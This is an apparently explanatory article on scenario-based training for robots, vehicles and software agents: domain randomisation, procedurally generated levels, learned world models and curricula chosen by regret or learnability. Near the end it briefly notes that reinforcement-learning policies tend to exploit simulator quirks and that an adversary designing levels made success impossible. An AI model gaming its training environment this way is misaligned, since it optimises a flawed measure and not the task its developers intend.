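# Scenario-based training for autonomous systems and its limits in producing open-ended generalisation

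## What scenario-based training is and what it is meant to achieve

Scenario-based training prepares robots, vehicles and software agents for use by having them practise in many different simulated situations. Developers rely on it because real streets, buildings and computer systems are too varied, and sometimes too dangerous, for a machine to learn in them by trial and error. They expect a system that has coped with enough different situations to cope with new ones too. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the new situation differs from those it trained on.

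### A delivery robot in simulated corridors

Before a small wheeled robot delivers parcels to offices in a real building, its developers might write a simulator, a program that computes what the robot's sensors would register and how its body would move. The simulator generates corridors that vary in floor friction, lighting, and the positions of obstacles such as crates and people walking by. A scenario is one run down one of these corridors, including the setting, the other actors and whatever happens along the way. The scenario space is the set of all scenarios the simulator can produce, given what its developers allow to vary.

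The robot's behaviour comes from a policy, a learned rule that turns what the robot observes (here, camera images and wheel readings) into what it does (speed and steering). The policy starts out little better than random. During each run the simulator issues rewards, numbers that go up when the parcel arrives and down when the robot hits something. The total for a run is called the return, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning. Over many thousands of runs, some kinds of corridor turn up often and others hardly ever, and these frequencies are the training distribution. The developers control it, for instance by drawing every setting at random, which engineers call domain randomisation.

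Real machines already learn this way. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (Golemo, Moniz and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that guides blind and partially sighted people. Its policy learns in a simulator that shows the world from above, with randomly generated paths, intersections, walls, obstacles and pedestrians. The policy sets forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Its reward has 14 terms. Eight are collision penalties, one for each pairing of the dog or its handler with ground off the path, a wall, an obstacle or a pedestrian. The other six reward a steady forward pace and clear space around both bodies, and penalise sideways movement, turning and jerks. Training takes about ten minutes.

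The team then tested the policy on the robot, without further training, in indoor and outdoor places that were not part of its training. The robot moved more smoothly than with a conventional planner that scores candidate paths, and its handler had fewer collisions. Succeeding in a new situation without further training is called zero-shot generalisation.

### Training on scenarios and testing on them

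Simulated scenarios are used for testing as well as training. The outcome of a run changes the policy in training but only measures it in testing. The word "training" is sometimes used for both. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, used "scenario-based training" to mean putting an autonomous system through varied situations to validate its programming, which is closer to testing than to training. *SidewalkBench* (2026) is purely a test, and runs nine existing navigation models through generated streets and scans of real ones. The models were weak at understanding how pedestrians behave and at keeping going over long routes.

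The most careful definitions of a scenario also come from testing, because carmakers and regulators need to agree on what a vehicle has passed. Standard 21448 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that can arise even when no component has broken. It defines a scenario as a description of how several scenes follow one another, with goals and values, under the influence of actions and events. A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings, the actors and the relations between them. A goal might be to stay between the lane markings, and a value might be to put pedestrians' safety ahead of financial damage.

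ISO 34501, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), defines a scenario more briefly, as a sequence of scenes that usually includes the automated vehicle and its interactions as it drives. ISO intends this to mean the same as the longer definition. Its example begins when a pedestrian steps into the street while the test vehicle approaches at a set speed. The vehicle should slow down and stop until the pedestrian has crossed. A run by the delivery robot fits either definition, with the reward serving as the goals and values.

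Driving engineers also distinguish a family of scenarios from a single member of it. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) calls the family a logical scenario, which gives a range for each parameter, and the member a concrete scenario, which picks one value from each range. Only concrete scenarios can be run. The ranges may carry probability distributions, as *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) explains, and concrete scenarios can then be sampled from them. This makes the logical scenario in effect a training distribution. If even one parameter is continuous, it yields infinitely many concrete scenarios, but they differ only in the parameters it includes. A simulator that varies only friction, light and obstacles in a corridor will never add a notice to a door, however many corridors it generates.

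### The training objective and the generalisation gap

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the formal picture. Everything that distinguishes one scenario from another goes into a context, $c$. For the delivery robot, $c$ would hold a friction value, a light level and a list of obstacle positions. The context stays fixed during a run and changes only between runs. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

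$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{train}}}\big[R(\pi, c)\big]$$

Here $R(\pi, c)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in scenario $c$, $p_{\text{train}}$ is the training distribution, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over scenarios drawn from it. A corridor that turns up once in a thousand runs has a thousandth of the total weight. What the robot does in a corridor that never turns up has no effect on the objective, so its behaviour there is a by-product of what it learned in other corridors.

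Developers, however, care about the return in the scenarios the robot will meet at work. Kirk and colleagues therefore define the goal as expected return over a separate set of test contexts, while the learner may practise only on the training contexts. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses the same arrangement, with one distribution over physical properties such as gravity and friction for training and another for evaluation. The agent cannot observe those properties directly, but a delivery robot, for example, could still detect that its wheels are slipping and slow down. Kirk and colleagues' definition allows this because the policy may use everything it has observed so far in the run. Changing behaviour during a task in response to observations, with the network's weights fixed, is called in-context adaptation.

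The difference between the two scores is the generalisation gap:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{train}}}\big[R(\pi, c)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[R(\pi, c)\big]$$

If the robot delivers 95% of parcels in its training corridors and 80% in corridors that its developers held back, the gap is 15 percentage points. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging a policy mainly by its test score and using the gap as a supplement, because the gap alone can mislead. A robot that moves at random fails equally often everywhere, so its gap is about zero. The size of the gap may also mean little if the rewards in the held-out scenarios are not comparable with those in training.

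The source of the held-out scenarios also matters. In Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels are generated by a program, the standard protocol is to train on 200 fixed levels of a game and test on the full range of levels the program can produce. Nearly every test level is new to the policy, but the same generator made them all. A small gap between training and test performance is therefore good evidence that the policy has not simply memorised its 200 levels, but it gives no evidence of how the policy would handle anything the generator leaves out.

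### New values, new combinations and new factors

Suppose the delivery robot trained on floors with friction coefficients between 0.4 and 0.9, then encounters a freshly mopped floor in a real building with a coefficient of 0.2. This is a new value, because the simulator had a variable for friction but 0.2 is outside the trained range. Further along, the robot comes to a crate in a dim stretch of corridor. This is a new combination, because the robot has steered round crates and driven through dim corridors, but the crates in training were always in bright light. At its destination, the robot finds a notice on the door asking callers to use another entrance. This is a new factor, because the scenario space had no variable for writing on doors and no reward depended on it.

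Kirk and colleagues use a numerical example to distinguish new combinations of familiar values from new values. A policy is trained with either friction or gravity varying between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 is a new combination of values that each occurred in training. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 uses values outside the training ranges. They think standard reinforcement learning is unlikely to succeed at all on the second kind of test, because nothing in training leads the policy to respond correctly to such values. They do not rule it out, since prior knowledge, assumptions built into the network's design, or adaptation during use might supply what the training scenarios did not.

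Extending the ranges of friction and gravity would never cover the notice on the door, because it involves a different variable. Pincombe made a similar distinction in *Scenarios for Trusted Autonomous Systems*, a 2016 talk from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Adaptability, in this account, may extend outside the ranges considered on known variables or to other variables, and the slide marks the second possibility "(rarely?)". Pincombe treats a scenario space as a set of variables that experts pick out from experience. Tests are sound within the sampled range, as a regression is, but beyond it one can only hope that they hold. Pincombe argues that the biggest problem is likely to come from critical variables that nobody has identified, and gives the example of HMS Glorious, a British aircraft carrier that German warships sank off Norway in June 1940, when it had neither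 an air patrol up nor a lookout in the crow's nest.

Road vehicles can have a problem similar to the one with the notice. ISO gives the example of a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the sign is missing from its specification. A sharper camera would not fix this. It would not help Milo either, because the map its policy receives shows walkable ground, obstacles, objects, pedestrians, dog and handler, but not the words on a sign.

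Whether something counts as a new factor depends on the simulator. If the developers had put writing on some of the simulated doors and made the reward depend on it, an unfamiliar notice might be only a new combination of known words. Developers can add any variable they think of, although this lengthens training, but they cannot deliberately add variables that have not occurred to them.

### Robustness, open-ended generalisation and imagination

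The most direct aim of scenario-based training is robustness, which is reliable performance under the kinds of variation that training anticipated. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a paper on defining and testing general ability in machines, equates robustness with handling new points from a known distribution after learning from a sufficiently dense sample of examples. For example, a delivery robot is robust if it copes with any mixture of flooring, lighting and obstacles within the ranges it was trained on.

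Open-ended generalisation means coping with new factors and new goals without a fixed list of what may come up. *On the Measure of Intelligence* describes two relevant levels. A flexible system handles a broad category of tasks, including situations its creators could not have foreseen. A robot that could make a cup of coffee in a random kitchen would qualify. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. The paper also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers. If developers give a robot a text reader and a rule to obey notices, it will pass a test involving a notice on a door, but much of the credit belongs to the developers.

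"Open-ended" has another technical sense, which concerns what a system produces. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its successive products both novel and learnable. The products are novel if there is always a less predictable one to come, and learnable if studying the earlier ones makes the later ones easier to predict. On this definition AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was open-ended in training, because it kept finding strategies that defeated people who had studied its previous ones. But it could only play Go, so a system can be open-ended in this sense without being able to cope with much novelty.

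Imagination here means representing situations or outcomes one has not experienced and using them to decide what to do, as when a person reads a notice, pictures a locked door and walks round the building. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) defines it more broadly, as representing something without aiming to represent things as they actually are, which includes daydreams that affect no choice. A machine can do something similar in form to the narrower kind if it has a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to actions, and tries out actions in the model before taking one. The model's predictions may still be worthless in situations its training did not cover.

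### The claim and what would bear on it

The disputed claim is that training on varied scenarios, however many, cannot give a machine the flexibility with which people imagine new outcomes. This is much stronger than the claim that such training often fails to do so, which could become false if a better learner were trained on the same scenarios.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis by Zhao (2025), reports that reinforcement-learning agents generalise poorly to environments unlike those they trained in, and follows recent studies in attributing this to weak reasoning. Agents that planned at the moment of decision, attending only to the relevant parts of the scene, did significantly better outside their training tasks. This suggests that the poor generalisation came at least partly from the agents themselves. But Zhao also found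 that most planning agents trusted the targets they imagined without checking them, including ones they could never reach, until a separately trained component learned to reject them. The agents evidently needed a way to tell which imagined outcomes were possible, as well as the ability to generate them.

Failures that persist as scenarios are added would support the claim, particularly if people cope with the same situations and there is a reason why still more scenarios would not help. One robot stuck at one door shows little, since its developers may have used a poor simulator or a small network. A system would count against the claim if it met a factor absent from its scenario space, or a goal it never trained on, and coped without further training or a built-in answer from its developers. In-context adaptation would be a fair way to do this. Evidence that the system chose its action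 by predicting outcomes would strengthen the counterexample, because a fixed habit sometimes produces the right action by luck. High scores on held-out corridors from the same simulator have little bearing either way, because they measure robustness.

Systems that use knowledge from outside their training scenarios are the hardest to evaluate. A delivery robot with a language model might read a notice and go to another entrance, using what it learned about notices from human writing rather than from the scenarios. It would have coped with a new factor, but it would still be unclear what the scenarios contributed.

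## How simulated situations are varied

The situations a robot meets in training depend on how its developers vary the simulation. They can set a simulator's parameters at random, write a program that builds whole levels or tasks, or train a world model on recordings and use it to generate new situations. These methods require different amounts of foresight from developers, and they leave out different things.

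### Random textures and random physics

Domain randomisation varies each of a simulator's settings within a chosen range, producing thousands of slightly different versions of the same task. It is meant to overcome the "reality gap", the differences between a simulator and the real world that can make a policy fail on a real machine. Engineers can also narrow the gap by making the simulator more accurate, but with domain randomisation they keep an inaccurate simulator and vary it so widely that reality has a good chance of falling within the variation.

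In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to locate simple objects, such as a cone or a cube, on a table from a single camera image. All the training images came from a basic renderer, with no attempt at realism. The program gave every surface in an image a random texture, either a flat colour, a gradient between two colours or a checker pattern. It also varied the lights, the camera's position and angle, and the number and shape of other objects on the table.

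The team then tested the networks on 480 webcam photographs. The average error was within about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, so some of the reality gap remained. A robot arm using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials on cluttered tables. The number of textures mattered a good deal. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply when the images shared fewer than 1,000 textures. With 1,000 textures, 1,000 images worked about as well as 10,000.

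*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to physics. Its policy controlled a robot arm that pushed a puck to a target on a table. The simulator varied 95 settings, including the mass of each part of the arm, the puck's friction, the height of the table and the delay between actions. Some ranges were very wide. For example, the mass of an arm part could be anywhere from a quarter to four times its normal value.

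With no further training, the policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials on the real arm. It had a memory, so it could judge the physics from the effects of its earlier movements. Two simpler policies without memory provide a cleaner test of randomisation, because they differed only in whether the physics varied during training. The one trained with varied physics succeeded in 67% of 12 real trials, and the other failed all ten of its trials.

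Peng and colleagues also attached a packet of crisps to the underside of the puck, and the arm with the memory-based policy still succeeded 91% of the time. The simulator did not include the packet, but the packet's main effect was to reduce friction, which the simulator did vary, so this may have been little more than a test of another friction value.

### The Rubik's Cube hand

Choosing the ranges by hand gets harder as the number of settings grows. A range that is too narrow may exclude the real value, and one that is too wide from the start may make the policy fail so often that it has nothing to learn from. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) set the ranges according to the policy's performance, a method they called automatic domain randomisation.

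The AI company OpenAI set out to solve a Rubik's Cube with a single five-fingered robot hand, using a policy trained only in simulation. An ordinary solver program worked out the sequence of moves, so the difficulty was in handling the cube. The policy had to carry out the moves by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

The simulator had $d$ adjustable settings. It drew each one, $\lambda_i$, uniformly between a lower bound and an upper bound:

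$$\lambda_i \sim U(\phi_i^{L},\ \phi_i^{H}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, d$$

For the control policy, the two bounds start at the same value, which the team measured on the real robot, so at first there is only one environment. The ranges then change as follows:

1. The algorithm picks one setting at random, say the size of the cube, and fixes it at its lower or upper bound. It draws all the other settings from their current ranges.
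2. The policy runs in that environment, and the algorithm records how many moves it completes.
3. When it has enough results for that bound, the algorithm averages them.
4. If the average reaches a high threshold, the bound moves outwards by a fixed step. If the average is at or below a low threshold, the bound moves inwards. Between the two thresholds it stays where it is.
5. The algorithm clears the results for that bound and begins collecting again.

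The simulator mixes ordinary training runs at random with checks of how well the policy handles the largest cubes used so far. It introduces larger cubes only once the policy can handle these, and withdraws them if performance drops. By the end of training, the simulated cube ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm wide and from 36 to 158 grams in weight. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

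To measure how broad the training had become, Akkaya and colleagues used the entropy of the distribution, averaged over the settings:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\big(\phi_i^{H} - \phi_i^{L}\big)$$

When this number goes up by 1, the typical range (in the sense of a geometric mean) becomes about 2.7 times as wide.

For the real-world test, the team chose one random scramble and ran every policy on it ten times. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up consistently. The full scramble took 43 moves (26 face turns and 17 flips), and half a scramble meant 22. In most tests, sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned, while cameras tracked the cube's position. The test in the last row of the table used cameras for both.

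| Training | Sensing of the faces | Entropy | Average moves completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors in cube | −0.57 at most | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in cube | −0.08 | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in cube | 0.47 | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, best policy | Sensors in cube | 0.48 | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
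| Automatic ranges, months, best policy | Cameras only | 0.48 | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

A success rate of 20% here is two trials out of ten. The hand was still far from reliable, although the scramble was close to the hardest possible, since almost every position of the cube needs fewer than 26 face turns. The typical range for the best policy was nearly three times as wide as when the ranges were set manually. That policy also had months of extra training on more computers, so the table does not isolate the effect of the wider ranges. The whole project used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

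A fairer comparison comes from a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a plain block to up to 50 target positions in a row. Two of the policies trained for about 14 days each, one with ranges set manually and the other with automatic ranges. Their scores in simulation were similar, with the manual policy averaging 42.5 successes and the automatic one 40.5. On the real hand, the manual policy averaged only 2.7 successes, while the automatic one averaged 13.3.

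Widening the ranges gradually also sped up learning. When the team trained policies from scratch with the ranges fixed at widths the automatic method had reached, the policies learned more slowly, and the wider the ranges, the slower they learned.

Akkaya and colleagues then disturbed the real hand in ways that the policy had not trained on. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand kept turning and flipping the cube in every case, but the team did not count successes, so nobody knows how much performance fell. Some disturbances were also newer to the policy than others. A glove mainly changes friction and the shape of the fingers, which is close to what the simulator varied. The simulator had also applied disturbances generated by random neural networks, to stand in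 for unmodelled physical effects, and these may have helped prepare the policy for the poking. Tying fingers together looks more like a change of a kind the policy had not met in training.

The team measured the effect of one serious disturbance in simulation by disabling a random joint partway through a run. Failures jumped and then declined as the run went on, an instance of in-context adaptation, but performance never returned to the level of an intact hand.

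### Levels built by a program

Procedural generation can change the structure of a situation as well as its settings, whereas randomising the settings of a corridor always produces another corridor. A program generates a complete level, map or task from a set of rules, and a random number determines which options it selects. For the delivery robot, such a program could lay out a whole floor of a building, with junctions, dead ends and doors in different places each time.

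The amount of variety an agent needs is easiest to measure in games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) measures it with Procgen, a set of 16 games built for the purpose. In each game, a program sets the layout of every level, the images used for objects, and where and when moving characters appear. It can generate a practically unlimited number of levels. They are not all guaranteed to be solvable, but Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% are.

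In the main experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels they had not seen. Agents with small training sets nearly always did much better on their training levels than on new ones. They needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do about equally well on both. In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels even raised the score on the training levels, although the agent practised each one less often. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to a natural curriculum, in which what an agent learns on some levels helps it with others.

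A second experiment shows how misleading a training score can be. The agents played a fixed sequence of levels, returning to the first level whenever they failed. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but when the team put the levels in random order, the scores showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

The number of levels an agent needs depends on the agent as well as the game. Among agents trained on the same 500 levels, those with larger neural networks did better on new levels, so part of the shortfall came from the agent. This is a reason to be careful with any claim that a certain amount of variety is or is not enough.

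Developers cannot generate an unlimited supply of situations for real robots, and they often rely on recordings of people operating them. In *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, Felix and Yanase (2026) argue that this produces a lot of data with little diversity, because a few teams record in the places they have access to. They propose collecting data from a wide community of developers who all own the same low-cost robot. Felix and Yanase are developing that robot, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

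Their abstract speaks of "proving" that new contributors help more than further recordings from existing ones. The paper has no experimental results. What it offers is a formula, a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The formula assumes that contributors are independent and that each has a probability $q(s)$ of recording a situation $s$. The chance that all $K$ contributors miss the situation is then $(1-q(s))^K$. Averaging over the situations that robots meet in use, $P_{\text{world}}$, gives the share of them that the data can be expected to lack:

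$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_{\text{unseen}}(K)\big] = \int P_{\text{world}}(s)\,\big(1-q(s)\big)^{K}\,ds$$

A situation that one contributor in a hundred would record has about a 37% chance of still being missing after 100 contributors. The chance is about 90% if only one in a thousand would record it, and a situation that no contributor would record stays missing however many people join.

This follows from the assumptions but does not establish the claim made in the abstract. The formula has no term for extra recordings by the same people, so it cannot show that new people add more than those recordings would. Contributors may also not be independent, because they may cluster in certain regions, languages and settings, as Felix and Yanase acknowledge. Even if a situation is in the data, the robot may not handle it.

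Felix and Yanase plan to test the hypothesis that, for a fixed number of training samples, a real robot will succeed more often in unseen situations as the number of different contributors, environments and objects increases. They will train on sets of equal size that come from different numbers of people. Procgen already offers a similar comparison, in which every agent practised for the same 200 million time steps and only the number of levels changed. Greater diversity clearly led to better results. But a single program built all of those levels, so the result is little evidence of whether a thousand strangers would supply more useful variety than one well-organised team.

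### Driving scenes from a learned world model

A developer has to write every rule in a level generator. A world model instead learns from recordings how scenes look and change. Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. It produces realistic three-dimensional environments that a user can move through.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, described its own version in *The Waymo World Model* (February 2026). According to the company, most simulation models for driving learn only from driving data that their developers have collected, so they can show little that the cars have not already encountered. Waymo started from Genie 3 and trained it further for driving. Because Waymo's cars use lidar, which measures distances with laser light, as well as cameras, this training taught the model to produce matching lidar data along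 with the camera images. The driving software therefore receives the simulated scene in the same form as data from a real street.

Engineers can control the result in three ways:

- **Driving actions.** The simulated scene responds to the car's movements. An engineer can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way to someone and find out whether it could safely have gone ahead. Methods that only reconstruct a recorded scene tend to break down visually when the car leaves the original route, because no camera saw the view from the new position. The world model fills in what is missing.
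- **Scene layout.** Engineers can change the roads, the traffic signals and what other road users do.
- **Language.** A written request can change the weather or the time of day, or produce an entirely artificial scene.

Engineers can use language prompts to generate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, a lion, or a pedestrian dressed as a tyrannosaur. When an engineer asks for an elephant in the road, the model can combine what it learned about elephants from general videos with what it learned about streets and sensors from driving. The elephant would be a new factor for a simulator built only from Waymo's recordings, but for Genie 3 it is closer to a new combination. The model can also start from an ordinary dashcam video and generate what Waymo's sensors would have recorded at the same spot.

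Long scenes are harder to simulate because the computation required grows and the quality becomes less stable as a simulation goes on. Waymo uses a more efficient version of its world model for these scenes. The company has published demonstrations of the model but has not published any measurement of how much it improves driving. Evidence of that has to come from what happens on the road, including Waymo's recalls.

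Genie 3's successor, Genie 4, came out in late October 2026. It can also take images as prompts, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that it adds sound and that only selected testers have access so far.

### Simulations of real robot tasks

A driving simulator mostly needs to reproduce the view accurately, because a car should only be in contact with the road. A robot that packs boxes constantly handles objects, so small errors in simulated weight or friction can decide whether it succeeds. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a method for such tasks that starts from one real example. World Labs, which develops world models, acquired the method when it took over the robotics firm SceniX in July 2026.

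Engineers first record the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task. They use these recordings to build an interactive simulation, which is meant to match how things move and look in the original. They then vary the appearance of the scene, the arrangement of the objects, the amount of clutter, the physics, the robot's starting state and the position of the camera. They train a policy on these variations and then run it on the real robot. World Labs calls this cycle "real-to-sim-to-real".

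This is domain randomisation with a much better starting point, because the central simulation comes from a specific real task. The list of things to vary closely resembles the one Akkaya and colleagues used. To check how well the simulation matched reality, World Labs had a two-armed robot pack a box and ran the same sequence of movements in simulation. It says that the objects moved in closely similar ways, that policies with no real-world training data have learned complex tasks and operated for hours on real robots, and that tests in simulation predict which policies will do better in reality. These are the company's own descriptions of its results. World Labs also acknowledges difficulties, such as cables and packaging that bend in ways simple models cannot capture.

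### Software environments in text

Software agents need varied practice too. An agent that manages files or searches the web normally trains on real programs, which take effort to set up and rarely fail in the particular ways its developers would like it to practise. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) replaces the programs with a language model that predicts, in text, what they would return. Formally, it predicts the next observation from a description of the environment, $c$, and all observations and actions so far:

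$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\ o_{\le t},\ a_{\le t})$$

The Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained the model on more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web search, programming tools and Android phones. For environments with a screen, the model works with a text description of what is on the screen.

The description $c$ can include instructions about what should happen. One example specifies a computer with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, on which a large program should download normally and then fail while unpacking. An agent trying to install the program has to notice the failure and find a way round it.

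For web search, the team had the model simulate about 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 invented but consistent facts. One includes a ranking of the 2029 smartphone market that lists invented phones from real brands. An agent cannot answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to learn to search. The invented facts are also hard to mistake for real ones later.

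The following table gives the scores of a fairly small agent, with 35 billion parameters, before and after it trained in these simulations. All five tests come from outside the simulations.

| Test | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | Everyday digital work | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| QwenClawBench | Everyday digital work | 47.9 | 55.0 |
| Tool Decathlon | Multi-step work across 32 applications | 32.4 | 36.1 |
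| MCPMark | Multi-step work with software tools | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| WideSearch, score per item | Collecting facts from the web | 34.0 | 50.3 |

The WideSearch result is the most striking, since the agent practised only on invented facts and improved at finding real ones. A much larger agent gained less, going from 70.1 to 74.0. The Qwen Team also trained the small agent with a live search engine, and over the first 60 training steps it reached 45.6, compared with 50.3 in simulation. The simulated training probably had the advantage because it was a harder exercise, so the result does not show that simulated search is better in itself. The simulated search engine was designed to leave full answers out of its result summaries, so the agent learned to open and read the pages. With the live engine, the summaries were often sufficient, and the agent opened fewer pages as training went on.

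The simulator's quality also mattered. When the team repeated the training for the everyday digital work with an ordinary language model in place of *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Claw-Eval score rose only to 66.7 and the QwenClawBench score did not improve.

The Qwen Team also used the same training to improve an agent directly. They taught the agent to predict what environments would return, then gave it real tasks with no further practice at carrying them out. It improved on all seven tests, for instance from 33.3% to 39.6% on a set of command-line tasks. In its written reasoning, the agent often predicted the result of a command before running it, and the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. The world model is now part of how the agent plans, as well as a source of scenarios.

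### What each method leaves fixed

Domain randomisation varies only the settings its designers choose, and experiments show that omitting one can greatly reduce real-world performance. Peng and colleagues retrained their puck-pushing policy several times, each time leaving one feature unvaried. With a fixed delay between actions, success on the real arm fell from 89% to 29%. Without random noise in the sensor readings it fell to 25%, and with a fixed puck friction to 48%. Tobin and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained on images without distracting objects. The error rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm on photographs with other objects in view but hardly changed on photographs of a single object, so testing only on single objects would have missed the problem.

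The automatic version has the same limit. It can find better ranges for friction and cube size than a person would, but it cannot add a setting, so the simulation would still lack the notice on the delivery robot's door.

A level generator is similarly limited by the game's rules. Procgen can produce any number of layouts for a game, but the player's goal stays the same. A programmer has to devise and add any new kind of goal.

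World models do not need such a list, which is their main advantage. A developer could ask one for a notice on a door without writing any code for notices. But their output depends on their training data, and where the data are sparse, it may look convincing and be wrong. Waymo can compare a simulated street with lidar recordings of real streets, but it probably has few recordings of elephants. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can also drift over time. A robot trained in such a world might learn that obstacles sometimes disappear if it waits.

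Errors of this kind are measurable in text. The Qwen Team had another AI model judge the predictions of *Qwen-AgentWorld* against what real environments had returned. The larger of its two versions averaged 58.7 out of 100, slightly ahead of every other model in the comparison. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities scored, and for web search the average was only 37.8. The gains in training show that a simulator can be useful without being very accurate. But Peng and colleagues point out that policies trained by reinforcement learning tend to exploit a simulator's quirks, and a learned simulator has unintended quirks that may be hard to find.

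Someone or something also has to tell a world model what to simulate. Waymo's simulations include the flooded street because someone thought to request it. The Qwen Team's results suggest that the requests can matter as much as the model. When the team trained an agent on software tools without giving the simulator specific instructions, the agent's score on Tool Decathlon fell from 32.4 to 31.5. The gain in the table appeared only when the instructions specified errors and missing results. People don't have to write every request, because a program can search for useful scenarios, for example by favouring those with high regret, where the policy scores far below the best achievable result.

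## How training scenarios are selected and invented

A simulator can usually produce far more scenarios than a policy has time to practise on, so developers need a rule for choosing among them. The simplest rule gives every scenario the same chance. Better rules choose scenarios based on what the policy can already do, and some systems also create scenarios that their designers never specified.

### Why random and worst-case choices waste training

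The delivery robot learns from differences between better and worse runs. In a corridor where it always succeeds or always fails, there is little to compare, yet uniform sampling keeps returning to both kinds. As *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) points out, many of the levels drawn this way add little to an agent's progress. (Researchers in this field usually call a scenario a "level", as in a video game.)

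Randomly generated scenarios also rarely contain structure. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) note that blocks scattered at random on a grid are unlikely to form walls, so an agent trained on random grids gets hardly any practice at mazes.

One alternative is an adversary, a second learning program that designs the levels and earns more reward the worse the agent does. It can do this most reliably by making success impossible, and in the grid world it produced mazes with unreachable goals. Dennis and colleagues also tried an adversary that applied extra forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. They raised the limit on its strength over 300 rounds of training. Once the adversary reached full strength, the hopper's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

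### Regret and learnability

A better rule compares the agent's score with what is possible. Regret is the gap between the best achievable return in a scenario $c$ and the return the policy $\pi$ gets:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} R(\pi', c) - R(\pi, c)$$

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) uses a simpler measure from earlier work, called learnability. If the agent succeeds in a scenario with probability $p$, the scenario's learnability is $p(1-p)$. Here $p$ is the chance of a successful run to learn from, and $1-p$ is the room for improvement. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time.

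Suppose the delivery robot has three corridors to practise in:

| Corridor | Robot's success rate | Best achievable | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: wide and empty | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| Impossible: walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable: crates and people | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

Uniform sampling would devote two thirds of training to the first two corridors, where the robot has little or nothing to gain. An adversary that minimised the robot's score would always choose the walled-off corridor. Regret and learnability are both highest in the corridor with crates and people.

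Regret and learnability can give the same scenario very different scores. In a corridor where a perfect policy would always succeed but the robot never does, regret is 1, the highest possible value, and learnability is 0. Selecting by regret would send the robot there even though it had no success to learn from. Learnability is misleading where success depends on luck. If a door opens on half of all runs whatever the robot does, its learnability is 0.25, the maximum, although there is nothing to learn. Rutherford and colleagues therefore apply the measure only to scenarios with no randomness of this kind and only two outcomes, success and failure. Learnability is more practical to calculate because developers can measure the success rate, $p$, by running the robot, whereas regret depends on the best achievable score, which they seldom know.

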